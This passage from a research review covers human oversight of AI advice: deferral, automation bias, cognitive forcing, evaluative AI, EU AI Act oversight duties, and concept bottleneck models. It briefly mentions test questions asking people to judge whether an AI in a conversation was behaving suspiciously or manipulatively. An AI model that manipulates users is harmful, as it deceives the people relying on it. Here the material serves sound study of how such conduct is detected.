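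Xu and colleagues first gave each question to either the model or the people, based on how confident each was. On 952 test questions, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. The best division reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain of 0.4 percentage points from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect division could have added only about nine points. The model's confidence also did little to identify those questions, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

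They then tried two kinds of help on questions where the model was least confident. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the model split each question into about nine subtasks on average and answered them all. People then gave their own answers to the subtasks where the model's confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The table shows the results for 122 test questions.

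| Who answered | Right |
|---|---|
| People without help | 28.4% |
| People shown the model's top two answers | 38.3% |
| People and model, divided by subtask | 26.3% |
| Model alone | 37.7% |

Seeing the model's top two answers clearly improved people's accuracy, but only to about the model's own level. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Deferral is meant to prevent this kind of overreliance.

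Subtasks failed for a different reason. None of the 17 deception questions was answered correctly, because the model divided up the subject of the conversation and left out the actual question. If an AI had given someone gardening advice, for example, the subtasks were about gardening rather than whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Without these questions, the study's figures give an accuracy of about 31% with subtasks, 25% for people without help and 30% for the model alone. Subtasks helped with factual searches and long documents, where the parts can be answered separately, but made people much less accurate on graduate-level science.

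The participants weren't experts. Specialists would probably have caught more of the model's mistakes on the science questions, but a stronger model would make fewer. In one set of deception questions, Xu and colleagues found that people noticed manipulation of a kind familiar from everyday life, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. A rule based on the type of problem might do better by using this difference, even where the model's confidence is uninformative.

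### Letting people decide what to delegate

The person can also choose which cases to give to the AI. This requires people to know their own limits, and two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know* suggest that explanations can help them do so.

In the first study, 149 German real estate agents decided, for each of four apartments, whether to predict the asking price themselves or delegate the prediction to an AI, without seeing what it predicted. A random half had first seen graphs of how the AI's predictions depended on features such as living space and year of construction, along with three worked examples. The analysis below covers the apartments whose features the agents saw before deciding.

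| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' expected share of accurate predictions | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Actual share (within 10% of the price) | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Share of apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error after delegation | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanation made agents less overconfident, and they delegated more. It apparently helped them recognize which apartments they would misjudge, but it doesn't seem to have taught them to predict prices. When agents had to decide whether to delegate an apartment before seeing its features, those who had seen the explanation were no more accurate than the others on the apartments they priced themselves.

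The agents still delegated too few apartments. The AI alone had an average error of €113,524, so the agents would have done better to delegate everything. A perfect division would have reduced the error to €92,450. Because the AI was so much better than the agents, part of their improvement may have come from delegating more apartments, regardless of which ones they chose.

The second experiment recruited 200 people who worked in finance or insurance to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, and its analysis covered 152 of them. With the explanation, the share of loans they delegated rose from 53.5% to 59.1%, and the share of correct final predictions rose from 63.2% to 66%. Their confidence fell more on loans that people usually get wrong than on loans they usually get right, so they became somewhat better at telling the two apart. The effect appeared mainly among participants who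 thought the AI's reasoning differed from their own, because an explanation that confirmed what participants already believed gave them little reason to doubt themselves.

These results weaken the claim that explanation is the wrong way to improve joint decisions. Here, explanation improved the division of work between person and model by changing what people thought of their own ability. But participants saw the explanation once, before they began, and never had to use it to judge an individual piece of advice.

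### What EU law requires

The law can rule out giving a model every case, even when that may be the most accurate division because the model is better than people at almost everything. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

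These duties don't apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that fall under EU safety laws.

Apart from the biometric rule, Article 14 doesn't require a person to make each decision. A bank could presumably let a model decide the clear loan applications and send the rest to its staff. But someone would still have to be able to notice and reverse the model's mistakes on the applications it decides. A deferral rule doesn't help that person, because it has already classed those applications as ones the model handles better.

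## The case for changing how advice is given

People can catch an AI's mistakes only if they look for them, and they often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to favor automated advice over one's own judgment, even when better information contradicts the advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of this bias. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

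Explanations were supposed to help people notice an AI's errors, but Romeo and Conti found that they often increase trust without doing so. Advocates of changing how advice is given think this happens because people skip the explanations, since reading one carefully takes far more effort than following the AI. They propose making the advice easier to check, getting people to think before they see it, or leaving out the AI's answer altogether.

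### Checking as a cost

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply follow it. They choose by weighing the effort each option takes against the value of a right answer.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a careful check always catches its mistakes. Checking then raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 100%. If a right answer earns 50 cents, each check is worth 10 cents on average. If it earns one cent, a check is worth 0.2 cents, and few people would spend a minute on it. An explanation makes checking more attractive only if it makes checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about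 as much work as doing the task.

They tested this with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits connected to the start, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, while people working alone in a pilot study were right 83.5% of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's route on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

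In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance when the mazes were largest (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference when they were 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Solving a small maze takes little more effort than tracing a route through it, so the highlighted route saved people hardly any work on those mazes.

The next experiment replaced the highlighting with written directions for the same route, such as "left, up, right", which people had to follow step by step on the maze. People given these directions overrelied more than those who saw the highlighted route, and about as much as those who saw no explanation. In another version, the highlighting turned blue where the route passed through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that people reject bad advice when the error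 is obvious.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation too. The lower payment was adjusted after each choice to determine how much they would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) for the highlighted route than for the written directions.

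Mazes are an unusually favorable case for explanations, because a person can prove a wrong answer wrong using only the route. Highlighted words in a hotel review show what influenced the model, but the reader still has to judge whether the review is fake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many common explanations are incomplete in this way. On their account, named concepts should help most when a concept is much easier to judge than the answer.

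### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick, habitual judgment at the moment of decision. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. When the advice comes from an AI, cognitive forcing makes it take more effort to accept, whereas a good explanation makes it easier to check.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of it with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

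Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestions immediately, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor. One version also showed a confidence score when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the same advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

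| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people without AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. Forcing also didn't raise accuracy over all meals. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with immediate advice but 67% with forcing, which offset the gain on the AI's mistakes. Forcing apparently replaced some overreliance with underreliance. With either kind of advice, people were less accurate overall than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

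Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least. The average ratings only partly support this. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64), but their trust (3.72 against 3.91) and their wish to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) didn't differ significantly. The main evidence is a correlation in which people who trusted or liked a system less did better when the AI was wrong. But noticing a mistake, such as an overlooked pile of rice, could also have led people both to reject the AI's suggestion and to think less of the system.

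The benefits may also be unequal. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing cut the rate of following wrong advice from 77% to 57% in the half with higher scores. The rate fell from 50% to 37% in the other half, but that drop could be due to chance. A significant result in only one half doesn't establish that the two halves differ. When the AI was wrong, the share of right choices about which ingredient to remove rose by similar amounts in both halves, 21 and 17 percentage points. The gains differed more for the complete swap in the same cases, where the share of right choices rose from 2% to 11% in the half with higher scores and from 3% to 6% in the other.

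Other experiments have compared showing people the AI's advice before and after they form their own opinion. In one by Agudo and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, people judged a defendant's guilt, and those who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But in a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, showing the advice first improved accuracy, although it also made wrong advice more harmful. Doctors who answered first tended to stick to their answer if the AI disagreed and to become complacent if it agreed.

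Having people answer before they see the AI's advice can't fix the complacency that sets in when the two agree. When the person and the AI make the same mistake, the advice looks like confirmation. Three studies in the review, including one with 124 police officers, found no general bias toward the AI, but participants favored advice that matched what they already believed. Effort alone doesn't explain that pattern, and making people commit to an answer first could strengthen it.

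Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found mixed results from attempts to improve reliance in general, including explanations. By their count, these attempts made reliance more appropriate in seven experiments and less appropriate in five, and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices.

### Leaving out part of the explanation

A system can also leave part of the work to the person by showing less. In one version of the maze task, the highlighted route stopped where it hit a wall. The 16 people who saw this version overrelied less than people who saw only the AI's answer, but not clearly less than those who saw the whole route. The blue highlighting, which added information, reduced overreliance further.

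Another option is to show the explanation and hide the recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes two earlier experiments of this kind. In 2022, Gajos and Mamykina found that people made better decisions and learned more when they saw an explanation without a recommendation. In 2023, Ma and colleagues always showed the explanation but added the recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right. This encouraged people to think for themselves and reduced overreliance. Like deferral, this method uses the AI's expected accuracy on each case, but the person still makes every decision.

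### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough, because the AI still determines which answer is discussed. Miller compares two friends. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and points out what speaks for and against it. Cognitive forcing only makes Bluster pause before speaking. In Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", the system may narrow down the options but recommends none. It gives evidence for and against whichever option the person wants to examine.

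The argument rests on research into how experts decide. They often use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anesthesiologists by Rudolph. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Ordinary explanations help little with that search because they mainly support the AI's answer.

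Miller illustrates the idea with a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The table compares this example with the usual form of advice.

| | Recommend and explain | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor sees first | "Basal cell carcinoma" | Melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis marked as likely |
| Evidence for basal cell carcinoma | Location on the back, color, scarring, occasional bleeding | The same four signs |
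| Evidence against it | Usually none | Asymmetric shape, itching, recent change in color |
| If the doctor suspects melanoma | At most, reasons why melanoma is less likely | Evidence both for and against melanoma |
| What the doctor does | Accepts or rejects the answer | Chooses a diagnosis |

Asymmetry and a recent change in color are well-known warning signs of melanoma. A doctor who sees them listed as evidence against basal cell carcinoma has a reason to consider melanoma next. With the usual form of advice, she might never see that evidence.

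Developers need a way to compute such evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of sign x for diagnosis h = log(P(x | h) / P(x | not h)).

Suppose 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 10% of the other lesions. Bleeding then has a weight of log(0.4/0.1) = +1.39. If 10% of basal cell carcinomas itch, compared with 20% of the others, itching has a weight of −0.69. The total is +0.69, which doubles the odds of basal cell carcinoma. If the doctor put its probability at 20% before considering these signs, it is now 33%. Adding the weights assumes that bleeding and itching occur independently within each group of lesions. The doctor can ignore a sign she considers irrelevant, such as dense hair in the photograph.

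Le and colleagues tested the idea with laypeople who judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as its age and location. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it, while a second saw that evidence without the prediction. A third group, the evaluative one, saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but not the prediction.

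The evaluative group made the most accurate decisions. They overrelied less than people who saw the prediction, but underrelied slightly more. People who saw evidence about only one price, without the prediction, underrelied more than the evaluative group. So hiding the prediction worked better when people could compare evidence about every option.

With this design, participants could still work out the AI's prediction by comparing the evidence. The three prices were equally common in the data, so the AI always predicted the price with the highest total weight. Participants' written comments show that the evaluative group relied more on the evidence and less on their own knowledge. Some may have worked out the AI's prediction and followed it. The study also had no group that worked without AI.

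Kornowicz included such a group and found no significant benefit. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each of four people and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. They received £3, plus up to £6 depending on their accuracy. One group had no help. Other groups saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against, or both. Another group, which represented evaluative AI, had one button that revealed the evidence for and one that revealed the evidence against. Kornowicz had predicted that this group would make the best decisions, but its decisions weren't significantly better. Participants made only superficial use of the evidence.

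The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues displayed some evidence from the start, while the participants with buttons had to ask for it. Twenty characteristics are also harder to weigh than six. Accuracy over only four judgments is a noisy measure, though, so the later experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Its result matches Miller's earlier acknowledgment that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

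Neither experiment tested the people Miller intended the method for, who make infrequent, important decisions and are accountable for them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also argues that the extra effort suits experts in fields such as medicine and law, if they have time to explore the options. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that comes closer to the skin example. It uses concepts detected in the image to present evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses. Kornowicz noted in 2024 that nobody had yet tested the tool with users. Neutral example-based support, described earlier, also withholds the AI's answer, but it shows similar cases instead of listing evidence.

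### Whether people check more when more is at stake

If people skip checks because they aren't worth the effort, they should check more when mistakes matter more. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in their maze experiment. They paid 114 people one cent for each right answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, and people followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was higher.

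Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite in a diagnostic task. The study analyzed data from 52 people who examined pictures of computer-generated creatures for an invented bone disease, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. The AI gave its diagnosis without an explanation. For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. For the high-stakes group, it was life-threatening and they could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

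With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it overrelied on the AI significantly more. Its median RSR (how often people rightly kept their own answer) was 33%, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

In Johnson's low-stakes group, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time roughly tripled the odds that people kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. In the high-stakes group, the same increase left the odds almost unchanged. The estimates therefore don't clearly support Johnson's conclusion that, under high stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. It is also uncertain whether the stakes felt different to the two groups, because both gave the diagnoses the same median importance rating, five out of five.

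Extra effort also helps more in the maze task than in the creature task. People can find out whether a route crosses a wall by tracing it, but they may study a strange creature for longer and still be unsure whether its posture counts as a symptom. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may then defer to the AI. Higher stakes can motivate people to check, but this helps only if checking can settle the question.

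Reminding people of their responsibility may not even motivate them to check an AI's advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI's help. Those who checked its recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. People checked more after learning that the AI could make mistakes, but stressing that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect on how much they checked.

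## Do a model's concepts mean what their names say?

Training only pushes a CBM's concept encoder, the part that turns a photograph into concept values, to match the labels. It doesn't guarantee that the encoder detects the feature a label names. If most of the striped birds in the training photographs stand in grass, an encoder that detects grass will match most of the labels but fail on a striped bird in snow. A volunteer who sees a blue box marked "striped chest" still assumes that the model found stripes on the bird's chest. Knab and colleagues distinguish what a concept means (its semantics) from how a model detects it in the data (its grounding), and the name on the screen covers only the semantics.

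### Which part of the image a concept depends on

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used saliency maps in an early check. These maps estimate how much each pixel influenced an output. The data were the same bird photographs and knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used. For the concept "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird. For "leg color", none of three methods of computing the maps highlighted the leg. Further maps also highlighted the wrong areas, although the models had predicted the concepts in those photographs correctly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports a similar result for a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow. The models could predict that its bill was shorter than its head without using the bill. Across the bird photographs, the eye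 often strongly influenced predictions of unrelated concepts.

The bird labels are the same for every bird of a species, which encourages a model to infer attributes from the species. A model that recognizes a Le Conte's sparrow by its face can output the right leg color without using the legs, so high concept accuracy on these photographs doesn't show that a model detects the attributes. This shortcut is less useful for the X-rays because their labels describe individual images, and two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different concepts.

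Saliency maps are uncertain evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing methods may not suit CBMs. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the images instead and measured how far the concept values moved. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the image that settles whether the concept is present, such as the chest for "striped chest". Nothing outside that region should affect the value. They propose three tests:

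- **Locality leakage** searches for the change outside the region that moves the concept value most.
- **Locality intervention** compares the image with others that have the same true value for the concept, and records the largest difference in the model's output.
- **Locality masking** covers the regions of other concepts. If covering the tail lowers "striped chest" from 0.9 to 0.5, the score for that pair is 0.4. A companion score records the effect of covering the chest itself, which should be large.

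Many widely used models failed even on data without misleading correlations. Raman and colleagues attribute this to encoders that can't always distinguish one concept from another.

The three tests aren't equally convincing. The search for the most damaging change can produce images unlike any real photograph, and neural networks are known to be fragile on such images. The comparison between images shows a large difference whenever a model misses faint stripes, even if it used the right pixels. Masking is closest to the practical question, although a photograph with a blank patch is also unusual.

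### How a concept value can carry more than its name

An encoder that uses only the chest can still pass on information that "striped chest" doesn't cover. This is called leakage, and it can occur because the concept value is usually a probability instead of a yes or no.

Suppose a model has to separate Savannah sparrows from song sparrows, which both have striped chests. The true label for "striped chest" is 1 for every bird, so it can't help. But the encoder might output 0.9 for 80% of the Savannah sparrows and 0.7 for the rest, and do the reverse for song sparrows. Both values count as "present", so a person sees the same blue box every time. The label predictor, which turns concept values into an answer, can treat 0.9 as "Savannah" and 0.7 as "song sparrow" and be right 80% of the time.

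Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If the two species are equally common, it takes one bit to tell them apart. The true concept label provides none of this information, while the model's value provides about 0.28 bits. Espinosa Zarlenga uses mutual information to define two forms of leakage. In the definitions, Cᵢ is the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's value for it, Cⱼ is the true label of another concept, and Y is the right answer.

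- **Task leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The model's value holds more information about the answer than the true label does.
- **Inter-concept leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The model's value holds more information about another concept than the true label does.

The sparrow example shows task leakage. It would also show inter-concept leakage if the lower value tended to occur with another concept, such as a long tail.

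This kind of leakage can make a correct intervention harmful. If a person confirms the stripes by setting the value to 1, the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 disappears. The label predictor has learned that high values mean "Savannah", so it predicts "Savannah" for every bird, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

Margeloiu and colleagues found strong signs of leakage when they trained X-ray models with just one of the ten concepts. With joint training, the typical error in the arthritis grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, and using all ten only lowered it to 0.42. A predictor given the single concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, so the joint models must have been using that one value to carry other information about the grade.

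Sequential training should prevent this, because the encoder learns the concepts before the label predictor is trained. Margeloiu and colleagues judged that sequential models with one concept did about as well as a predictor given that concept's true value. But the sequential models' errors were slightly lower for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the other, which suggests that some information leaked in these models too.

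In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) confirmed that sequential training doesn't stop leakage. They trained a model to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". Neither the training data nor the test data contained any fours or fives. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The predicted concept values were still informative because they reflect how far an image is from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A nine presumably gets a higher value for "four" than a zero does.

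Rounding the values to yes or no removes this kind of detail, but it doesn't remove all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of randomly chosen, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together hold a surprising amount of information about the images.

Leakage gets worse when a needed concept is missing. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had values for only two of them. Someone who knew only the true labels of those two could be right at most 75% of the time, because the third decides the answer when those two differ. The jointly trained model still separated the "yes" and "no" cases almost perfectly, because each of its two values had come to carry information about the missing concept. Its AUC was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the two true labels. (AUC is the chance that a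 model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

Leakage also appears in models that work from photographs. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) measured it by predicting the answer from the concepts least related to that answer. If the model's values for those concepts predict the answer better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage in a CBM trained on human labels was 0.10 for birds and 0.41 for predicting the gender of celebrities from their faces. In the celebrity task, much of the leakage came from the values for "big lips" and "bald".

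### A formal definition of alignment

Detecting the wrong region and leaking information both make a concept value depend on something other than the named property. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, offer a definition that covers both faults. They treat the person as an observer with a vocabulary of concepts c₁, c₂ and so on. An image is the product of these concepts and of everything else, such as lighting and background, which they call style. Apart from random noise, a model's value ĉᵢ is aligned with the person's concept cᵢ if

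ĉᵢ = μᵢ(cᵢ),

where the function μᵢ either always rises or always falls as cᵢ increases.

The equation requires ĉᵢ to stay the same as long as cᵢ does, whatever else in the image changes. The grass detector fails because its value changes when snow replaces the grass, even though the chest stays the same. The leaking sparrow model fails because two birds with equally striped chests get different values. The condition on μᵢ lets a person read the value as "more" or "less". If the value were high for plain and heavily striped chests but low for lightly striped ones, nobody could interpret it from the name.

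Neither high concept accuracy nor a low leakage score establishes alignment. The grass detector can also be accurate on familiar photographs. Debole and colleagues note that concepts cannot leak if they depend neither on each other nor on style, but concepts that don't leak may still depend on either. In their experiments, some models with very inaccurate concepts leaked little because the concepts' values held little information of any kind.

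The definition is hard to test directly because researchers have to change one property of an image while holding all the others fixed. They can do this with computer-generated scenes but rarely with photographs. Alignment also depends on whose concepts the model is compared with. If two birdwatchers disagree about which heads are crested, no single value can be aligned with both of their concepts.

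### Should developers remove leakage?

Most researchers who study leakage want to eliminate it. They argue that interventions become unpredictable if they overwrite hidden information, and that people can't follow a model's reasoning from concept names if those names don't cover all the information it uses. They also warn that a label predictor may use the hidden information as a shortcut that fails under new conditions.

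Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage is often useless because its concepts are incomplete. A set of concepts C is complete if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0,

which means that once the concepts are known, the image X adds almost nothing about the answer Y. Few real sets meet this standard. A model that classifies animals without the concept "scales" will struggle to identify reptiles, however well it detects fur and stripes. Developers can't foresee every concept a task will need, and labeling them all is expensive. They can then either accept a less accurate model or let it use information that its concepts don't name.

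Espinosa Zarlenga's proposal is to control leakage instead of removing it. Each concept's internal representation would have two parts: C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the residuals R hold all the information about the answer that the named concepts miss.
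- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". What concept i adds to the prediction is in the part that a person can change.

To encourage this, developers add a third term to the usual joint training:

task loss + λ × concept loss + λ_int × L_int.

L_int is the task loss after the training program sets every concept to its true value. In the example with two striped species, both birds would then have a value of 1 for "striped chest". The model could lower L_int only by encoding the difference between the species in some other value, where an intervention on the stripes would not erase it.

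Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimizing L_int leads to sufficiency. For a given encoder, the lowest value L_int can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the concepts and residuals are known:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The data fix H(Y | C), so training can lower the total only by increasing the information in the residuals. However, the proof assumes that interventions change only the concept part, and it doesn't show that training will produce this separation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it will, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. Reading a concept from the place where the program always inserts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

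In an experiment that supports this idea, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network to identify birds while inserting true concept values into 22 of its internal units. The training loss didn't reward those units for predicting the concepts, but the units still came to track the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. Correcting the units' values later improved the network's answers.

The main test used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. It compared an independently trained CBM, which has little leakage, with a hybrid model that added 500 unnamed values to those concepts.

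| | Independent CBM | Hybrid with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Species right | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Shared with an independent CBM: the five most heavily weighted values for each species | 4.45 of 5 | 4.31 of 5 |

The 4.45 comes from comparing two independent CBMs that differ only in their random starting point. Without L_int, the hybrid shared only 2.01 of the five values. When the program corrected their concepts, models of this kind hardly improved without L_int but improved a great deal with it.

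This disproves the claim that leakage always spoils interventions, at least for a simulated expert. The results are less informative about inspection. The five largest weights may match, but they don't show how much the 500 unnamed values contribute together. That contribution must be large, because accuracy rose by 26 percentage points. The independent CBM computes its answer from the 22 displayed values alone, so a person can follow how it reached even a wrong answer, although Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no model with incomplete concepts can fully explain its predictions. With the hybrid, the same person may find all 22 values correct and the answer wrong, with no visible cause.

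It is also unclear whether each named value represents only the concept it is named for. Mahinpei and colleagues had already tried giving a model a spare, unnamed value to represent a missing concept. The spare value didn't reliably do so, and the named values still mixed concepts. That experiment didn't use L_int, which may help. But Espinosa Zarlenga mainly reports how accurate the named concepts are, and such mixing can't be detected from accuracy alone.

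Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a serious safety concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general. That doesn't make them less dangerous in a leaky model. Espinosa Zarlenga also cites evidence that leakage can severely weaken interventions when new images differ from the training data.

The better choice therefore depends on what people do with the concepts. People who mainly correct the model benefit from the extra accuracy, as long as the images resemble its training images. People who read the concepts to decide whether to accept an answer have more reason to want a model that uses only those concepts, if it is accurate enough to be worth consulting.

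### Tying concept names to pictures

Reducing leakage doesn't show a person what a model treats as a striped chest. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, address this by putting prototypes between the image and the concepts. Their model, the PGCM, works in four steps:

1. A segmentation model cuts the image into parts, such as the hair, skin, lips and nose of a face.
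2. An encoder compares each part with the stored prototypes and gives each prototype a probability of being the best match.
3. The part takes its concepts from the prototypes, weighted by those probabilities.
4. The model rounds each concept to yes or no, and a label predictor computes the answer from them.

Suppose a part has an 80% probability of matching prototype A and a 20% probability of matching prototype B. If "wavy hair" has a value of 0.95 for A and 0.10 for B, the part's value is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. The model rounds this to 1 and counts wavy hair as present. Rounding discards the exact value, which is the main route for leakage.

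A person can check the concepts in an alignment table, where each row shows a prototype's picture beside its concepts. In the model for celebrity faces, one row shows a hairstyle with the labels "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". The table also defines each concept. For example, a part counts as having brown hair only if it is similar enough to one of the pictures labeled "brown hair". Halfway through training, the program replaces every prototype with a real image part. It also computes each prototype's numbers from its picture, so they can't contain information that the picture lacks.

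Someone who finds a mistake in the table can correct a row's concepts, delete the row or add a new picture. Unlike an ordinary intervention, the change applies to every later image. To test this, Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on pairs of handwritten digits after relabeling 30% of the threes as ones and 30% of the fours as eights, so some prototypes showed one digit with the label of another. Deleting the wrong rows raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Training on clean labels gave 99.2%.

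A person can also reject a prototype for a single image, which changes all the concepts the part got from it. This made each correction more effective than in an ordinary CBM on birds, whose attributes are strongly related, but correcting one concept at a time worked better on faces.

The PGCM was about as accurate as an ordinary CBM on digits and birds. On faces it was less accurate, with a concept accuracy of 78.5% compared with the CBM's 81.3%, and a final-answer accuracy of 83.0% compared with 84.0%. More prototypes can improve accuracy but give people more rows to check. The faces model had 120 prototypes and the birds model had 350.

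Segmentation adds work, and poor segmentation makes the concepts worse. The face dataset came with outlines of each part, which Colamonaco and colleagues used to train a segmentation model. For scenes of geometric objects, they used an existing general-purpose model but had to supply a box around each object.

For the bird photographs, the PGCM skipped segmentation and treated the whole image as one part. It was also trained on another network's numerical summary of each photograph instead of the pixels. A row that lists "striped chest" beside a whole Savannah sparrow can't show whether the model used the chest, so the method doesn't yet resolve the doubts that saliency maps raised about bird concepts.

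A person can verify that a prototype has wavy hair, but even with good segmentation, the table doesn't show how the encoder determines which new images count as similar to it. In earlier experiments with prototype models, people often couldn't see the similarities the models had computed. PGCMs may do better because their training rewards prototypes that look like the parts they match, but Colamonaco and colleagues ran no user study.

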